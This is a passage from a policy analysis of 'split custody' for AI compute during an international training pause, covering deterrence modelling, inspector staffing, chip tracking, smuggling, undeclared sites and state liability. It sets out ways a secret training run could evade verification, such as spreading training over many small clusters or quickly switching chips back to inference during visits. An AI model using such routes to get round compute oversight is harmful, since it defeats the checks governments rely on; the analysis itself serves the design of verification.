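The game stops applying at month 31.8 because the follower no longer has time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. Cooperation doesn't break down at that point.

The agreement is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the main example's monitoring cost, a pause between them could never start, but at half that cost it could. The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. Gan finds that this would make the pause more valuable to both and extend cooperation in the main example to month 25.5.

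These dates depend on illustrative values for the four outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and on a fixed 12-month window in which the leader could cheat, so they are not forecasts. If the leader's window also shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end as early as month 12.4. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts.

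The most important simplification for split custody is that every finding is true and public, so there are no false alarms, and no host hides what it knows or disputes what a reading means. The only downside of monitoring that is counted is the resources it uses, which leaves out the danger that a monitor will steal the AI model. Monitoring also deters cheating only if the threat to restart training is credible. In a version with much higher risks of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating in the first six months.

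### What split custody would have to save

By Gan's standard, deterrence may not need four hosts. If B has a 50 percent chance of catching a joint run within the response window, B alone exceeds the 32 percent that the example requires. Reassurance requires more findings than deterrence. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10 percent, the countries would need about six times as many a month, and in the example they wouldn't pay for them.

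More hosts could also slow the response. If B accuses the company and C disputes the evidence for two months, the delay has the same effect as a slow restart. In the main example, that delay would shorten the period of cooperation by eight months. Letting each host switch off its own site without waiting for agreement would avoid some of the delay, but only for violations that depended on that site.

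Split custody might also lengthen the response window by keeping hardware out of a violator's reach. The follower with as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. By Gan's formula, it would need about 8 months if it could use only a quarter of that power. A pause could then start at the main example's monitoring cost, but it would hold for only about three months. This assumes that the follower has no other chips. It also ignores the possibility that some of the hardware the leader needs for a restart is on the violator's territory.

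Split custody helps monitoring only if enough monitoring to deter violations costs less than it would with inspectors at fewer sites. Hosts that already run the grid and customs posts might achieve this, depending on how many staff the extra sites need. But when two hosts study the same company records, both pay for findings that one could have produced. If that doubled each country's monitoring costs, the pause in Gan's example would never start.

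## How much does each extra site add to the work of inspection?

Monitoring a gigawatt cluster split across four sites would take about twice as many inspectors as monitoring it at one site, but would add little to the cost of equipment. The work becomes unmanageable only when the chips are spread over hundreds or thousands of small sites. Split custody does almost nothing to solve the separate problem of chips at undeclared sites.

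### Costs per site and costs per chip

Some of the work recurs at every building, whatever its size. Before inspectors can enter, the host has to agree on who may come, how much notice they must give, what equipment they may bring and what data they may take away. If country A held the whole cluster in the four-country example, there would be three such arrangements, one each for B, C and D. If each country had a site and admitted the other three, there would be 12. A single treaty could cover them all, but each host would still need its own laws and permits. For Scher and Thiergart, one advantage of centralizing computing is that fewer governments would have to take part for monitoring to work.

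Every site also needs sealed instruments, spares, and people who can install and repair them. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* depends on building special-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centers. Engineers would design the hardware once, but a crew would have to visit every site, and each repair might need witnesses from several governments.

Other inspection work depends on the number of chips. Fitting a probe to each of 720,000 chips takes about as much work in one building as in four. The same is true of the baseline count of chips at each site when monitoring begins. If servers hold eight chips each and an inspector needs two minutes to check a server, the count takes 3,000 hours. A team of 20 could finish it in about 19 working days.

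If a single team inspected the sites one after another, the company would have time to truck chips from a building the team had already counted to one it hadn't. To prevent this, inspectors would need a team at every site on the same day, or seals and serial numbers that nobody could swap. If the chips were all in one large building, inspectors could watch the doors until they finished counting.

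Chips could also report their own location, so that later counts would take less work. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that answers messages from servers around the world, each of which times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers from that server. Inspectors could use this to confirm that a chip was still in D without visiting, and the work would hardly depend on the number of sites. But the method would require new chips or an added processor, and a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

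### Staffing the sites

Staffing a post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. After holidays, sick leave and training, one person works about 1,825 hours, so each post needs 4.8 people.

Suppose a 250-megawatt site has six posts: the gate, the loading dock, the room where the network cables leave the building, the room that receives the monitoring data, and two patrols of the server halls. Six posts need 29 people, and four such sites need 115. A single one-gigawatt site would need eight patrols, but it could still have just one gate, one loading dock, one cable room and one monitoring room. Its twelve posts would need 58 people.

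The table extends this rule to smaller sites. It also gives the chance that inspectors visit a particular site in a given month if they pick two different sites at random.

| How the gigawatt is divided | Posts | Staff | Chance of a visit to a given site each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 1,000 megawatts | 12 | 58 | 100% |
| 4 sites of 250 megawatts | 24 | 115 | 50% |
| 20 sites of 50 megawatts | 88 | 422 | 10% |
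| 100 sites of 10 megawatts | 408 | 1,958 | 2% |

The extra staff for four sites would cost little compared with the hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites a cloud company that imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips in servers worth some $4.6 billion, or roughly $34,000 per chip. At that price, the example's 720,000 chips would cost about $24 billion. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, including housing and travel, a staff of 58 costs $17 million a year and a staff of 115 $35 million. The yearly difference is less than 0.1 percent of the hardware's price.

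Published estimates for the equipment are also low. Rodriguez and Cox report that under Plan A, the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. In the example, the added cost would be $24 million to $240 million. Most of that would pay for devices attached to chips and cables, so splitting the cluster would change the amount only slightly.

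If the equipment costs $100 million and lasts five years, equipment and staff would together cost about $37 million a year for one site and $55 million for four. That is an increase of about half. In Gan's model, the pause would never start if the cost doubled. Staff may be harder to find than to pay, because each site needs some people who can tell a declared job from a suspicious one, and few have practiced this.

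A shutdown would need fewer inspectors. David (in Somerville) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A pause that began today would therefore probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. At a site that is switched off, inspectors could stop monitoring data and watch only the breakers, the doors and the chips. The site would need its full staff of inspectors only when better tools allowed it to reopen.

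### Visiting at random

Inspectors can save staff by making surprise visits instead of living at the site, but a fixed number of visits is less likely to catch secret training as the number of sites grows. Suppose a company trains secretly at one site for three months while inspectors make two visits a month. With four sites, the chance that they visit the right one at least once is 88 percent. With 20 sites, the chance is 27 percent, and inspectors would need to make ten visits a month to raise it back to 88 percent.

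This problem affects local runs much more than joint ones, because a joint run takes place at every site, so a visit to any of them might reveal it.

Inspectors may also miss a secret training run when they visit, since the operator may need only minutes to switch the chips back to inference. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of exposing the run, the chance of exposure over three months falls to 58 percent with four sites and 14 percent with 20. Sealed instruments that keep recording between visits would help a good deal, because inspectors could examine what happened while they were away.

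### When sites become too small to find

Inspectors have to know where a site is before they can visit it. The UN brief calls computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale development needs large clusters. A small cluster is much harder to notice.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how enforcement weakens as the clusters that matter get smaller. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. Finding hidden chips fails first. They expect the other two tasks to remain feasible for small clusters, because monitors can check chips one by one and can follow new chips from the factory, where a handful of companies make the essential parts.

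Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they count as 10 megawatts. Such a site could fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

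The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a test of one program that recognizes data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the number of candidates rises steeply as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite gives 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Millions of commercial customers use about as much electricity as a data center of that smaller size.

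If four countries split a gigawatt, each site would still be far above this range, at 25 times the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would have more sites to guard, but they would know where the sites were. The danger is that an agreement that allows four sites might later allow 40, and then 400.

### MIRI's registration thresholds

Agreements with low limits have to deal with small sites from the start. In MIRI's plan to consolidate chips, a cluster must register if it has more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips spread over several buildings still count as one cluster if they work on a task together or have connections with a combined speed above 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this speed is below that of normal AI networks but above that of almost any internet connection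 outside a data center. The aim was to leave ordinary people alone while stopping unmonitored clusters from joining up to train a dangerous model.

The original rule was hard to enforce against someone who secretly gathered thousands of chips in clusters of 16 or fewer and trained one model across them over ordinary internet connections. This was already illegal because the clusters would be working together, but an inspector who found one would see only a small cluster that looked lawful, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

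MIRI studied the problem with a simulator that extrapolates published training experiments to larger networks. In April 2026, MIRI added a third threshold, which requires clusters to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips). Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that much memory.

Memory matters because older chips can have a lot of it relative to their speed. An A100 with 80 gigabytes has about a third of an H100's computing power, so the original limit would have allowed around 50 of them in one cluster, with 4,000 gigabytes in total. More memory lets each cluster hold a larger model without splitting it over a slow connection. MIRI found that under the new limit, secretly training a frontier-scale model costs nearly twice as much and needs five times as many clusters.

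Such an operation would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI thinks somebody would probably talk, and that a surprise inspection of one cluster might lead to the others, although the operator could disguise the links with misleading traffic. It thinks these methods, together with the initial round-up of chips, make it highly unlikely that a network of this size could stay secret.

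This reasoning is much weaker for a run that barely exceeds MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations. At the speed used earlier for an H100, about 320 chips, or 20 clusters of 16, could do that in 90 days. Training across separate clusters is less efficient, so the operator would need about 40 clusters by Epoch AI's extrapolation. Each would draw only 22 kilowatts, and a few trusted technicians could look after them all. The model would be well behind the frontier, so the violation would be less dangerous, but inspectors would have very little chance of finding it by looking at buildings.

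Smaller runs may also become more dangerous over time. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander warns that better chips and algorithms may eventually allow a university-sized computer to train a dangerous AI. He thinks an agreement that doesn't depend on trust would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few such machines. A long enough pause would face this problem with or without split custody.

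### Lawful traffic between countries

Split custody can make forbidden traffic less conspicuous. A regular two-way exchange of terabytes between data centers in countries A and D would be alarming if companies only trained models within one country, but it might be routine if they often trained across borders.

Suppose permitted jobs produce 99 such exchanges for every forbidden one. An inspector who checks an exchange at random then has a 1 percent chance of finding a violation, and the company can cite the 99 permitted exchanges as examples of legitimate use. Checking each exchange also takes time at both ends of the link.

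The agreement could avoid most of this work by banning all training runs that cross borders during the pause. The small jobs needed for safety research would easily fit in one building. The links could still carry customers' requests and finished models, but any regular exchange of updates would again be suspicious. Companies would lose only some convenience, because the pause would already have stopped the large runs that need several sites.

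### Chips that go missing

Each extra host also adds a place from which chips can disappear. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is roughly 3 percent of the world's supply and a third of China's. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, though courts have yet to rule on most of those cases.

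Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a more recent and higher figure in *No Red Flags*, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be enough power for about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

Borders are part of the problem because a chip can leave one country with valid papers and never reach the address on them in the next. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces routes through universities and Southeast Asian trading companies, and finds that buyers exploit gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. Split custody would require hundreds of thousands of chips to cross borders legally, followed by years of replacements and repairs. If 2 percent of the example's chips failed each year, about 14,400 would leave the four sites for repair or disposal, and a thief could hide working chips among them.

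A baseline count helps inspectors work out how many chips are unaccounted for. The cloud company with the $4.6 billion of imports is Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and has data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap gives investigators something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the other 50,000. Finding it required both the import records and the count at the sites.

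Smuggling rates for ordinary trade probably overstate the risk at the four training sites, because each site would have inspectors at its loading dock and ordinary warehouses rarely do. Even so, a loss of 3 percent would be more than 21,000 chips, enough for a sizable secret project. All four hosts would have to keep good records, because a thief could exploit a careless customs service in any one of them.

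### Undeclared sites

Even if the four hosts accounted for every chip in the cluster, they might miss an unreported fifth site. Split custody belongs to the first of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks, which is stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. They note that most proposals pay more attention to this task than to the other two. They write that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

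Plan A, which gives the most optimistic figure for how much computing an agreement could cover, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander explains that most chips are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing is in large data centers that countries could declare.

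Public records don't yet support a figure that high. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. Even if inspectors know who owns the chips, they may not be able to find the building.

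Governments could do better than public researchers because they can demand sales records, question staff and use intelligence. The 98.5 percent estimate may be achievable, but it depends on customer records staying accurate after a chip's first sale, and smuggling makes them inaccurate. Many smuggled chips may now be in large Chinese data centers that Beijing could declare, so smuggling alone doesn't show how many chips are hidden. But the smuggled share in Epoch AI's estimate is twice the 1.5 percent expected to be missed under Plan A.

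Even 1.5 percent of the world's chips would be about 300,000, more than any one of the four sites holds. Plan A can work with that many chips hidden because its declared projects keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with them, and Alexander says that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a full pause, the declared projects would stop advancing. If the 300,000 hidden chips were as fast as H100s and worked together efficiently, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is more than xAI used to train Grok 4.

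Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of this range would be hard to hide. The problem should shrink with time. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, and inspectors need to search thoroughly only when the agreement begins.

### Staff and knowledge that hosts already have

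Supporters of split custody can reply that counting inspectors overstates the added work, because the host country already employs customs officers, police and electrical engineers who speak the language, live nearby and don't need visas. Foreign inspectors would have to arrive with many of the same skills or learn them.

In the example, the hosts could fill three of the six posts at each site, leaving twelve in total for foreign inspectors, the same number as at a single large site. Customs officers could staff the loading dock, police officers the gate, and local engineers one of the patrols. The total work would still be greater, but the hosts would pay for half of it and might already have some of the staff.

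Whether the others would accept this depends on whom they suspect. D's police are useful guards if the worry is that A's company will cheat in D. But if the others fear that B will seize the chips on its own territory, they can't rely on B's police, and the site there still needs a full outside team. A host country without an AI industry can also guard a site as well as any other, but it might have few engineers who can judge whether a power reading fits the declared work.

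Local knowledge could be more valuable in the search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that flying over a suspicious building requires access to the airspace, and checking its electricity use requires help from the power company. A government has both on its own territory, and it may also hear noise complaints from the building's neighbors.

Some of the computing that matters to a pause is already outside the countries that use it. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips accessed remotely in other countries together make up almost half of China's AI computing. Inspectors in China would never find the remote chips, but authorities in the host countries could count them. Those authorities could also compare deliveries with a buyer's electricity supply. US prosecutors allege that one company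 received a large share of $2.5 billion worth of servers, although it couldn't store or use them all, and that most of the servers it had ordered for the accused went on to China.

A government can do all this without holding part of a split cluster. The plan by Scher and colleagues already relies on member states' police and intelligence agencies to locate chips, and it gathers the hardware in a few places. Hosting a large site might give D's officials more practice in recognizing AI equipment and a stronger reason to look for it. But D's power company would know about an unexplained 10-megawatt customer whether or not D hosted a quarter of the cluster.

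## Which authority answers for each site?

Under split custody, no single authority answers for a site unless an agreement names one. The host state, the operator and the operator's home state each hold some of the powers and records. Governments are likely to compete for duties that give them control, such as admitting inspectors, and to avoid burdensome ones, such as explaining missing chips.

Answering for a site involves at least six duties: declaring it, admitting inspectors, handing over records, ordering training there to stop, explaining any discrepancy, and taking the blame for a breach. In the four-country example, the site is on D's land, but A's company runs it. The chips came from A under an export license, which is a government's permission to send controlled goods abroad.

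| Duty | D, as host | A, as home state and licensor | A's company, as operator | Governments claiming the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the site | Knows the building and its power supply | Knows which chips it licensed | Knows the chips and their work | A and D |
| Admit inspectors | Controls the border and can force the doors | May claim a veto over what foreigners see | Controls the server rooms | A and D |
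| Hand over records | Can give orders to anyone on its soil | Can give orders to its company anywhere | Holds most of the records | A and D |
| Order the halt | Can cut the power | Can tell the company to stop | Carries out the order | A and D |
| Explain a discrepancy | Has the customs records | Has the license records | Has the inventory and repair log | None |
| Bear the blame for a breach | Says the company did it | Says it happened in D | Isn't a party to the agreement | None |

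Having two authorities claim the same site can be almost as bad as having none. A and D might declare different numbers of chips, or each might leave the declaration to the other. If they give the company conflicting orders about its records, it has to disobey one of them.

### Two thousand missing chips

Suppose A's license records show 180,000 chips going to D, but inspectors count only 178,000. The missing chips are about 1 percent of the site's total and would cost $68 million at the price used earlier. Together they would draw less than 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to spot reliably. They could still exceed the limit in MIRI's draft agreement after about two weeks.

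A says D should answer for the chips, because D's customs service recorded their arrival. D replies that its officers only stamped sealed crates, and that the company took charge of the contents. The company says it sent 2,000 faulty chips to a repair firm in A, so A should know where they are. The company's account is plausible, since a site of this size would lose 3,600 chips a year at an annual failure rate of 2 percent.

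All three statements could be true, but following each one would lead the inspectors to someone else. Someone would have to compare the three sets of records chip by chip to settle the matter. Export-control officials already track physical goods by serial number, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

| Last record of the chip | Where it probably went missing | Who can investigate |
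|---|---|---|
| A's license list | On the way to D | A and the shipping firm |
| D's import record | Between the border and the server room | D and the company |
| The company's repair log | Inside D, after it left the site | D's police |
| D's exit record | On the way to the repair firm, or inside A | A |

The comparison works only if the records are accurate. A company that had sold 2,000 chips could list them as faulty, so an entry is better evidence when the person receiving the chip has also signed for it.

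But nobody has to make this comparison. A may not want inspectors from B to see what it exports, D's law may keep customs data confidential, and the company may treat its repair log as a trade secret.

### Two governments with authority over one building

A and D both have a legal basis for their claims. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, so D's law applies to the site. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its citizens and companies abroad, so A's law still applies to the company in D.

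*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls a foreign operator a "jurisdictional hook" for its home government. Such operators could keep records, check AI companies' claims about their computing use, and enforce rules. But a government with a legal claim over an operator may still be unable to get the data or stop the work. That depends on its power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation, and any agreements with other states.

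Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the US:

share within reach of US law = 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

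The US might therefore claim some authority over about three-quarters of global capacity. The figure is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power and the data end in 2024. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. An inspector with only public records wouldn't know which home government to approach about those sites.

Chinese companies operated only 5 percent by value, though this is probably an underestimate. A pause agreement that relied mainly on operators' home governments would therefore give the United States much more reach than China. China would have good reason to prefer an agreement that relied on host governments.

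A government can restrict access to an AI model through a company based in its own country, as the US did in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license and takes effect immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Lawfare notes that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

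According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the order required Anthropic to get a license to export or re-export its Mythos and Fable models, or transfer them within a country, to any foreign person in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without details of the security concern. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government had lifted the restrictions by July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

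The order's legal basis is uncertain. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's prompt releases any technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Regulators have also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

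A would have a stronger case in D. The chips are physical goods that crossed a border, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology. Inspectors from B who wanted to rerun the company's declared work would need those weights, so A could insist that they needed a license. If A's chip license also covered transfers within a country, A could claim a say over the missing chips even if they never left D.

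The European Union's authority comes from its market, since its AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If A's company sold its models in the EU, the Commission could ask how it had trained them in D, even if neither A nor D was an EU member.

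That would give a third authority a claim to some of the company's records. It would do little to help find the missing chips, because these powers concern models, not where hardware is. A secret project could also avoid offering its model in Europe.

### When a host can't plead ignorance

D's authority over the site doesn't automatically make D responsible for what happens there. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain sued Albania, but the International Court of Justice (1949) couldn't establish who had laid the mines. It held that control of territory neither proves that a state knew about a wrongful act there nor shifts the burden of proof onto that state.

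But the court also held that the state can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what it did to find out. Because the injured state often can't collect direct evidence on foreign soil, it may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired toward British cruisers that May. Laying the mines within about 500 meters of the coast would have taken at least two hours. To test whether people on shore could have noticed, experts sent out a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, and observers at a lookout point saw and heard it clearly. Albania also opened no investigation after the explosions. The court concluded that the minelaying couldn't have happened without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should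 have warned the ships.

By the same reasoning, D would have to explain how it had searched for the 2,000 chips. It could show that it had checked its customs records, questioned the dock workers and searched nearby warehouses. A prompt investigation would help its case, even if it never found the chips.

This might lead a cautious host to monitor less. Albania's vigilance counted against it, and a host that guards the gate and reads the power meter would likewise find it harder to claim ignorance. The pause agreement would therefore need to set a minimum standard of monitoring and treat failure to meet it as a breach.

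### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Under the articles, a state is responsible only for acts and omissions that count as its own. These include what its police, customs officers and other agents do in their official roles, even when they disobey orders. The state generally isn't responsible for private conduct, and even a state-owned company is normally treated as separate from the state.

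A company's conduct does count as the state's, however, if the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or if the company was using governmental powers the state had given it. If D's law gave the company's guards official authority over the inspectors' seals, their handling of the seals might count as D's conduct, though the company's other business wouldn't.

The test for control is demanding. In the 1980s, the United States financed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua sued. The court held that the contras' abuses would count as acts of the United States only if Nicaragua showed that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. General control over a force that depended heavily on American support wasn't enough. So A's export license, or even a large subsidy, would not make the company's secret training run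 an act of A.

A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent private conduct. In an example from the International Law Commission, a host government isn't responsible for the actions of a crowd that seizes an embassy, but it is responsible if it doesn't take all the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

Much therefore depends on what each state promises in the pause agreement. If A promises only that its government won't train new models, a private company's secret training run may not put A in breach. If A promises to prevent its companies from training anywhere, B has a much better case against A. D could also promise to prevent training on its territory. Both promises would then cover a company from A operating in D, so the company couldn't escape supervision by working there.

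D's responsibility for the missing chips might depend on one official's conduct. If a customs officer in D took a bribe to let working chips leave as scrap, that conduct would count as D's as long as the officer was acting in an official capacity, even though it broke D's own law. D also could not excuse a breach by saying that its law kept customs data secret.

Several states can also be responsible for the same loss, and each answers for its own conduct. Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines in the 1946 case, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the ships. If D checked the crates carelessly and A failed to supervise its company, neither could use the other's fault as a defense.

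The law is less clear about how much each would owe. Australia had administered the Pacific island of Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and Nauru later sued Australia alone over its phosphate lands. The court let the case proceed but left open whether Australia might owe all or only part of any compensation. Australia settled by agreeing to pay an amount equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

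### One declaring party for each site

States could avoid some of these disputes by naming one government to declare each site and answer questions about it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* deals with a similar situation. Under its rules, a state that has a facility on another state's territory can be the "inspected State Party".

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must still let notified inspectors enter the country immediately and do all it can to get them safely to the site. The convention's rules for choosing inspectors apply to both states, so the host is also involved in that decision.

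Copying this definition into a pause agreement wouldn't settle which state answers for the site in D. Because a private company owns the site, A could deny that it was A's facility, while D could say that it was A's in every respect except location. The agreement would have to name the responsible state. D seems the better choice if the main fear is that A will protect its own company, since D can check the company's figures against D's power and customs records.

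When the chips went missing, D would have to respond. But D couldn't search a repair shop in A, and it wouldn't have the license list unless A supplied it, so the agreement would need to require A to help.

A single declaration would also remove a check. Inspectors discovered the gap by comparing their count with A's records. If D had stolen the chips, it could have declared 178,000 from the start. D could therefore answer the inspectors' questions while A and the company still file their own records with them. This is partly similar to nuclear inspection, where the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, divide duties at the same plants.

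### Host agreements signed in advance

Governments could settle many of the details before the chips arrive. The US government's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement* is a template for agreements between the United States and the international chemical weapons inspectorate, with blanks for the facility's name and location. A version for split custody would also need to bind the operator's home state, and the operator would have to accept it as a condition of running the site.

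For the site in D, it could include:

- a shared register of serial numbers, with a signature each time a chip changes hands
- a standing license from A for inspectors to examine the equipment and, under agreed safeguards, the model
- a rule on whose order the company follows if A and D disagree
- a deadline for each party to supply its records after a failed count

Frequent comparisons would make missing chips much easier to investigate. If thieves removed 300 chips a month, a monthly check could reveal the first 300 while the delivery drivers still remembered the shipment and the camera footage still existed. An annual count might find 3,600 missing, with no sign of when thieves took them.

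Existing deals with host countries suggest that the terms won't become uniform on their own. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds large differences between US partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in how much operational control the US has, how clear the governance is, and how much sovereignty the host keeps. A pause agreement would need minimum terms for every site, or the company could move sensitive work to the host with the weakest terms.

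National security orders are a more serious problem. A letter like the one Anthropic received could suspend the inspectors' license in an evening. By sending one, A would break the host agreement, but its company would probably obey anyway, as Anthropic obeyed an order it opposed. D could also override the agreement with the legal powers over foreign companies that Brookings warns about.

No contract can prevent this, but one can limit the damage by requiring all three parties to deposit new records with the inspectorate each day. A sudden order would then cut off only later records, and the inspectors could still trace chips that had gone missing before the order.

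### Joint liability

A and D might have less reason to blame each other if either could have to pay for the whole loss. For example, under the UN convention on damage caused by space objects, if two states' space objects collide and damage a third state, that state can claim full compensation from either one. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if they can't establish each one's share of the fault. The International Law Commission treats this as a special arrangement that states have agreed to, so a pause agreement would have to include such a rule explicitly.

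In the missing-chips case, the two states would each pay $34 million for the hardware if the cause remained unknown. A state that could prove the other was at fault would pay less, so both would have a reason to produce their records. B would no longer need to work out which of the two was responsible before making a claim.

But compensation is a poor remedy for a secret training run. The chips' price is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model trained on them would be, and nobody could calculate the damage in advance. A neutral country might also refuse to host a site if it might have to pay for misconduct by A's company.

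Joint liability could make monitoring worse. If A and D both expected to pay for a gap, both would have a reason to hide it from B. The agreement could reduce this danger by punishing concealment more heavily than the loss. For example, a state that reported missing chips within a week might owe nothing unless it was at fault, but a state that concealed the loss would lose its right to host or operate a site.

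### A commission for disputes

Someone still has to decide whether an explanation is good enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (July 2026) raises a broader version of this problem. It objects that Plan A describes how governments would watch each other's computing and threaten to destroy it, but not how they would settle disagreements before that point. In the scenario, the two presidents settle the dispute over AI that learns on the job by bargaining and shouting at each other.

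The critic argues that an agreement should narrow the range of possible outcomes, so that the stronger side can't decide each dispute by force. The World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do this by giving states a procedure to follow. The critic expects governments to hesitate before signing a deal that lacks such a procedure, since a failed negotiation could destroy much of their economies.

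One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the right choice. The author offered to adopt a better arrangement if somebody proposed one that worked. The author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would significantly improve on the present situation, although countries would have to "muddle through" individual disputes.

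The critic answered that the lack of structure would make the plan harder to adopt, because each leader would be giving a rival the power to damage the economy. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no equally clear signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and each government might fear that the other would use the threat for unrelated reasons.

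The objection is convincing about adoption. An agreement with no set procedure for disputes might be better than none, but a government deciding whether to sign will want to know what happens after an accusation. The critic also doubts that the United States and China could accept the same procedure, since each would object to one that favored the other. This seems less of a problem for missing chips than for dangerous research, because where a chip went is a factual question that a commission could investigate without deciding which kinds of AI are safe.

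The commission would need the right to collect all three sets of records, question the people who signed them, and inspect places where chips might have gone. It could also apply a default rule that whoever last signed for a chip must account for it. If the company's log showed 2,000 chips leaving for repair, but D had no exit record and the courier had never signed for them, the company would have to account for them. If D's customs officers had signed them out but the repair firm had never received them, the commission would question the courier, and A and D would have to help trace the shipment.

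If no one had taken responsibility for explaining a discrepancy, this rule would assign it to someone. That wouldn't prove guilt, because an honest company might have lost a form or a thief might have forged one. The commission would still need evidence before finding that A or D had broken the agreement.

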